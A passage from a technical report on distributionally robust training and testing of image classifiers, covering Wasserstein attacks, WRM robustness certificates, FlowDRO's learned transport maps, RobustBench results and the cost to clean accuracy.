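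The results in the table also depend heavily on the choice of loss. An ideal W2 attack on accuracy lowers it at least as much as a pointwise attack with the same limit. Yet with DLR, the W2 attack left accuracy 21 points higher than AutoAttack did under the ℓ∞ limit. Changing only the loss, from DLR to ReDLR, lowered accuracy by 33.5 points. That is almost twice the gap between FlowDRO and ℓ∞ PGD on VGG-16, so tuning could easily produce a gap of that size. The ReDLR figures are still only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might lower them further.

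The same study gives a quick estimate of how much accuracy a small shift could remove. Let C be the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. If a small attack leaves both averages nearly unchanged and reduces accuracy to A_δ, the risk is about C·A_δ + W(1 − A_δ). This can't exceed the worst-case risk V(δ). Rearranging, and dividing by the same expression for the original accuracy A, gives approximately

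A_δ/A ≥ (W − V(δ))/(W − V(0))

For example, suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy, a risk of 0.3 and an average loss of 1.8 on misclassified images. If the worst-case risk within the radius is 0.6, the ratio is at least 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so accuracy should stay above about 72%. The earlier linear approximation gives the worst-case risk for small δ.

Computing these estimates for 100 images took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimates are reliable only for small shifts. At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the estimated lower bound was above the measured value for some networks. FlowDRO's shift is far outside the useful range. Its risk of 32.32 is higher than the original loss per error, so the estimate is negative.

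### What would a convincing test look like?

An engineer testing a latent-space map should run the classifier on several versions of the same test images.

| Version of each test image | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Original | Accuracy before any change |
| Encoded and decoded without moving | Errors due to the autoencoder |
| Code moved the same distance in a random direction | Errors due to movement of any kind |
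| Code moved by a tuned pointwise search | How much harm a direct search can do |
| Code moved by the map | How much harm the map does |

People then have to label the moved images. The engineer should choose these images at random, not by the size of the change, and mix them with originals and plain reconstructions. The labellers shouldn't see the original label or the classifier's prediction. They also need the option "can't tell", because a blurred shape between a 0 and an 8 has no correct label. For such an image, the engineer should check whether the classifier's confidence is suitably low. With 500 images, the margin of error is at most about 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to check whether changed labels account for a 17-point lead.

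The competing attacks need as much tuning as the map. PGD needs more steps and restarts until the risk stops rising, and it should be tried with several losses and on both pixels and codes. The pixel comparison should also include AutoAttack. W2 PGD with ReDLR is the closest rival because it can also divide its budget unequally. One method may do better with small changes and another with large ones, so comparing them at a single distance isn't enough. Plotting real errors against distance would show where each does better. Including robustly trained networks would show whether the map finds anything that existing defences miss.

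In their April 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning perturbation parameters such as γ with criteria from the task itself, including stress-test performance. For an image classifier, the natural criterion is the number of errors that people confirm. Choosing γ by the classifier's loss alone would mean always picking the largest value available, because worst-case risk never falls as γ grows. Beyond some point, though, confirmed errors should become rarer as more images change class. A moderate γ is therefore likely to be the most useful for finding a classifier's mistakes. The engineer should choose γ on one set of images and report the errors on another.

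## Does training on worst-case distributions make a classifier more robust?

A classifier that has learned to resist one adversary may still fail against another, so modellers want a guarantee that covers every nearby distribution. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi derived one for their training method, WRM, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017).

### A bound for every nearby distribution

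As before, let φ(θ) be the highest penalised score that any opponent can reach against θ. Then for every distribution Q,

R_Q(θ) ≤ φ(θ) + W2(P, Q)²/(2γ)

The argument is the one behind the dual form: an opponent who chose Q would score R_Q(θ) − W2(P, Q)²/(2γ), which can't exceed φ(θ). (Sinha and colleagues write γ for the price of a unit of squared distance, which is 1/(2γ) here, and their radius is δ².)

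Suppose φ(θ) is 0.40 and γ is 0.5. Any distribution at a W2 distance of 0.2 from P then has a risk of at most 0.40 + 0.2²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.44. At a distance of 1 the bound is 1.40, and at a distance of 3 it is 9.40, which is too loose to be useful.

The bound is exact at the distance δ(γ) that the worst-case distribution for this γ reaches. At other distances it is usually too high, as the earlier calculation for the three cats showed.

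The guarantee bounds the loss, which only loosely limits the error rate. When a classifier gets an input wrong, it assigns the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.693. A risk of 0.44 therefore allows an error rate of up to 0.44/0.693, or 63%. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy this way requires a bound below 0.07.

### The extra term for finite data

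The modeller can compute φ only on n training examples. Training chooses θ to do well on those examples, so the average φ over them is likely to be too low. Sinha and colleagues correct for this by adding a term ε_n(t) to the bound. If the loss is bounded, the corrected bound holds for all θ and Q at once with probability at least 1 − e^(−t).

For a model with d parameters, the main part of ε_n(t) grows like √(d/n). With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4, before multiplying by constants. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a risk of 2.30, so the corrected bound is useless for a network of that size. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for security-critical work, and they leave out ε_n(t) when they plot their certificate.

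They also offer a more practical version, which uses the test images as the reference distribution. This bound covers every shift of those particular images, with no extra term. It also limits the average loss after any attack that moves each image by at most δ in Euclidean distance, because such an attack stays within W2 distance δ. If the modeller fixed θ before looking at the test set, this bound differs from one for the population only by ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 test images whose penalised scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.01.

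### When the certificate fails

A search that stops at a lower peak returns too small a value for φ, and the resulting "bound" may be false.

For the earlier cat at 2.4 with γ = 5, gradient ascent stops at a score of 0.121. If P consists of this one cat, the modeller would conclude that no distribution at a distance of 4.41 has a risk above 0.121 + 4.41²/10, or about 2.07. But moving the cat that far, to −2.01, gives a loss of 2.13.

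This can't happen below the threshold 1/ρ, apart from small numerical errors, but networks with ReLU layers have no usable threshold. Sinha and colleagues proved the earlier NP-hardness result for these networks by a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. They recommend smooth layers such as ELU, which replaces ReLU's sharp corner with an exponential curve.

Even with smooth layers, someone has to check that γ is small enough. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. This check is only approximate, because the loss may curve more sharply somewhere between the example and its destination.

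### The first experiments

For small γ, we can see what WRM does to a classifier. If the loss is nearly linear around x, the best penalised score is ℓ(x) + γ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²/2, so

φ(θ) ≈ R_P(θ) + (γ/2) E‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

Training on worst-case inputs is then close to ordinary training with a penalty for steep slopes. Wang and colleagues derived a similar result for their regularised W∞ problem. When the radius shrinks and the regularisation weight shrinks faster, the penalty is the radius times the average slope.

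Sinha and colleagues tested WRM on MNIST with a convolutional ELU network, using a γ of about 1.36 in this report's notation. They compared it with ordinary training and with three kinds of adversarial training, including PGD, all matched to the distance that WRM moved its inputs. Every method classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. WRM had the lowest error under PGD attacks, both those that limited the Euclidean size of the change and those that limited the largest pixel change. It also had the flattest loss. Under the same penalty for movement, an adversary moved the test digits least when attacking WRM, and the distances differed by orders of magnitude between the methods.

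At this γ, the search had a single peak for 98% of the training data. When Sinha and colleagues doubled γ to about 2.71, this was no longer true for more than 10% of the data, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Compared with methods trained on larger ℓ∞ changes, WRM did better under small attacks and worse under large ones. They describe WRM in this range as a heuristic like the others.

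These were useful results in 2017, but MNIST is an easy dataset and each attack took only 15 steps. WRM has since looked much weaker on CIFAR-10, as in the tests by Xu and Zhu described earlier.

### FlowDRO's robust training

Xu and colleagues proposed a version of the double loop in which a neural map takes the place of the separate searches. Their Algorithm 2 repeats these steps:

1. Update the map T for a few steps, to raise the penalised score against the current classifier.
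2. Move the training images through T.
3. Update the classifier once on the moved images.

The map keeps its weights from one round to the next, so it can improve gradually. Xu and colleagues trained a separate map for each class.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Three-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18, already trained on ImageNet |
| Space in which inputs move | 784 pixels | 192 latent coordinates |
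| γ | 5 | 5 |
| Map updates per classifier update | 3 | 2 |
| Classifier updates, all ten classes | 10,000 | 15,000 |

They gave WRM the same γ and adjusted its inner search so that both methods trained for about the same time on one graphics processor. They then attacked the test images with PGD under Euclidean and ℓ∞ limits, for two randomly chosen classes and for all ten.

Each attack's size is given as a fraction of the size of the images. For attacks below 0.2, the flow-based classifiers made slightly fewer errors than the WRM classifiers, except in one two-class test on CIFAR-10. Above 0.2, the flow-based classifiers did clearly better.

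This advantage appears mostly at perturbation sizes that other researchers rarely use. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest value in a photograph is usually close to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 lets every value change by about 51/255. The standard CIFAR-10 test allows 8/255. Changes of 51/255 are easy to see, and some images may no longer match their labels. Near the standard size, the two methods performed almost equally well.

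The choice of γ also favours the flow. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the single-peak condition already failed for many digits at γ = 2.71, and the value in this comparison, 5, is almost twice as large. The networks differ, so the threshold may differ too, but WRM was probably used well outside its intended range. Wang and colleagues also write that WRM suits small perturbations, not large ones. A fairer comparison would tune γ separately for each method and report how far each one moved the training images.

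The experiment used PGD as its only attack and didn't compare against ordinary training or PGD adversarial training. So it is decent evidence that a learned map can beat WRM when both have the same γ and training time, but it doesn't show whether either method is competitive with the usual defences.

### Robust image classifiers in 2026

Most researchers now compare defences with AutoAttack, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results for all 186 robust models in four sections of the RobustBench leaderboard. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the leaderboard's top scores were two years old in July 2026. Models published elsewhere may have done better since.

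The table shows the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each section. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) between robust models and ordinary models with the same architecture.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average clean-accuracy gap, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −7.9 points |
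| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.5 points |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, which takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small deviations of its internal features from their averages. This may inflate their scores. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to the added operation lowered the CIFAR-100 score from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of another group's older network, which was trained with 50 million synthetic images. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores could be a few points too high for the same reason.

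This probably also explains why *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, in first place on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard seems to rank models by their accuracy under the strongest known attack on each, not under AutoAttack alone. *RobustBench* invited adapted attacks from the start, to stop people from building defences that work only against AutoAttack.

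These leading models rely on pointwise adversarial training, large networks and, in several cases, a lot of synthetic data. None was trained with transport maps. FlowDRO's classifiers have no AutoAttack score to compare with the leading models' scores. Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 in their 2026 work, but they moved feature representations instead of photographs, and they report that their worst-case search needs fewer computing resources. Transport maps may be absent from the leaderboard partly because researchers who use them haven't entered, since its tests use pointwise limits, which a W2 method doesn't target.

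### What does robustness cost on ordinary images?

Worst-case training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. Suppose there are nine dogs at x = 0 and one cat at x = 1, and the classifier labels an animal "dog" if x is below a threshold t and "cat" otherwise. Any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies all ten animals correctly.

With a loss that counts errors, the opponent will move an animal a distance of up to √(2γ) to cause an error. When γ is below 0.5, this distance is less than 1, and the best robust threshold lies between the two groups, so clean accuracy stays at 100%. When γ is above 0.5, the opponent can push all nine dogs across any threshold that leaves the cat on the correct side. The modeller does better by putting the threshold at √(2γ), beyond the cat. This protects the dogs but misclassifies the cat, so clean accuracy falls to 90%.

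Sinha and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a two-dimensional test where about 70% of the points belonged to an inner class. WRM pushed the boundary outwards, away from the larger class. It had room to do so because the researchers had removed the points near the true boundary. MNIST digits are also easy to separate, which may be why robustness had so little downside there.

Robust training lowers clean accuracy substantially on harder datasets. In Bunzel's comparison, the gap between robust and ordinary models is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Only two of the 184 robust models with a matched baseline had higher clean accuracy than that baseline, both by about 0.4 points. About half of the models were matched to a related architecture rather than the same one. The gaps in the table use only exact matches, but the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and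 model collections, so differences in training recipes account for some of the gap.

However, on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, the ten most robust models average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models. Larger networks and more data seem to improve both clean and robust accuracy, but robust training still lowers clean accuracy for a given network size or amount of data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* also reports a modest loss of clean accuracy from its defence and calls this a common trade-off.

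These figures come from pointwise training. To measure the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for a transport map, someone would have to train the same network with and without the map and plot the two accuracies against each other for several values of γ.

### Does robustness carry over to other shifts?

The certificate covers any Q that is close to P in the chosen distance, whatever caused the shift. But many natural changes, such as the one-pixel shift discussed earlier, produce a Q that is not close to P in Euclidean distance, and the bound grows with the square of that distance.

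Robustness to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others. WRM trains against Euclidean changes, and on MNIST it also reduced errors under small ℓ∞ attacks. Under large ℓ∞ attacks, it did worse than methods trained against them. Conversely, as noted earlier, networks trained against pointwise attacks were more vulnerable to an attacker with a shared W2 budget.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with separate limits on the largest pixel change, the Euclidean change and the sum of all changes. All ten were trained for the first limit, and their accuracy under it ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. According to *Auto-ART*, testing with several limits exposes worst-case failures that testing with one misses. An engineer who expects different kinds of attack should therefore ask for the lowest accuracy across them.

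The most encouraging result for natural shifts comes from a control problem. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. During training, an opponent changed the state that followed each action, with the usual penalty for how far it moved the state. They then altered the physics and measured how many steps, up to 400, the agent kept the pole up.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
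|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Nobody designed these changes to exploit the agent's weaknesses, yet robust training helped the agent a great deal and didn't hurt its performance in the original environment. But the agent had only two actions and a coarse grid of states, so this is weak evidence about classifying photographs. AutoAttack scores don't settle the question either, since Bunzel warns that results may differ for corrupted inputs or other distribution shifts.

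### Choosing a distance that fits the task

One objection is that robust training wastes effort on shifts that will never happen, such as the faint pixel noise discussed earlier, which may make up most of the worst-case distribution. Zhu and colleagues raise a similar concern about sets defined by moments, such as the mean and variance, which can include distributions very unlike the reference. They prefer sets with an adjustable radius, but a smaller radius only shortens the moves without making their directions more realistic.

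The usual reply is to change the ground distance, which is the cost of moving a single input. The proof of the certificate doesn't depend on squared Euclidean distance. If c(v, x) is the new cost and W_c(P, Q) is the lowest average cost of any coupling of P and Q, then R_Q(θ) is at most the new penalised value plus W_c(P, Q)/(2γ).

For example, give each coordinate i its own weight a_i and let c(v, x) = Σ a_i(v_i − x_i)². The first-order condition becomes

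v_i = x_i + (γ/a_i) ∂ℓ(v)/∂v_i

If one coordinate measures overall brightness and has weight 1, while the others have weight 100, then equal slopes move brightness 100 times as far. These weights would suit a camera that will work in changing light. An infinite weight keeps a coordinate fixed. Sinha and colleagues suggest using infinite weights to confine changes to a small region of an image, such as the area a sticker would cover on a road sign.

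The new transport cost also has to keep the inner search manageable. With a weighted cost, the search objective is guaranteed to have a single peak if γ is below the smallest weight divided by ρ, so giving a direction a small weight can lower this threshold. Sinha and colleagues also tried the squared largest pixel change as a cost. It doesn't add curvature in every direction, so their convergence guarantee no longer applied and they had to use a heuristic search.

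Another way to choose the cost is to measure distance in a latent space, as Xu and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, but the certificate then covers only images the decoder can produce. In every case, the modeller has to know something about the coming shift before training. If the weights in the cost are wrong, the classifier may become robust to changes in light when the actual shift comes from a dirty lens.
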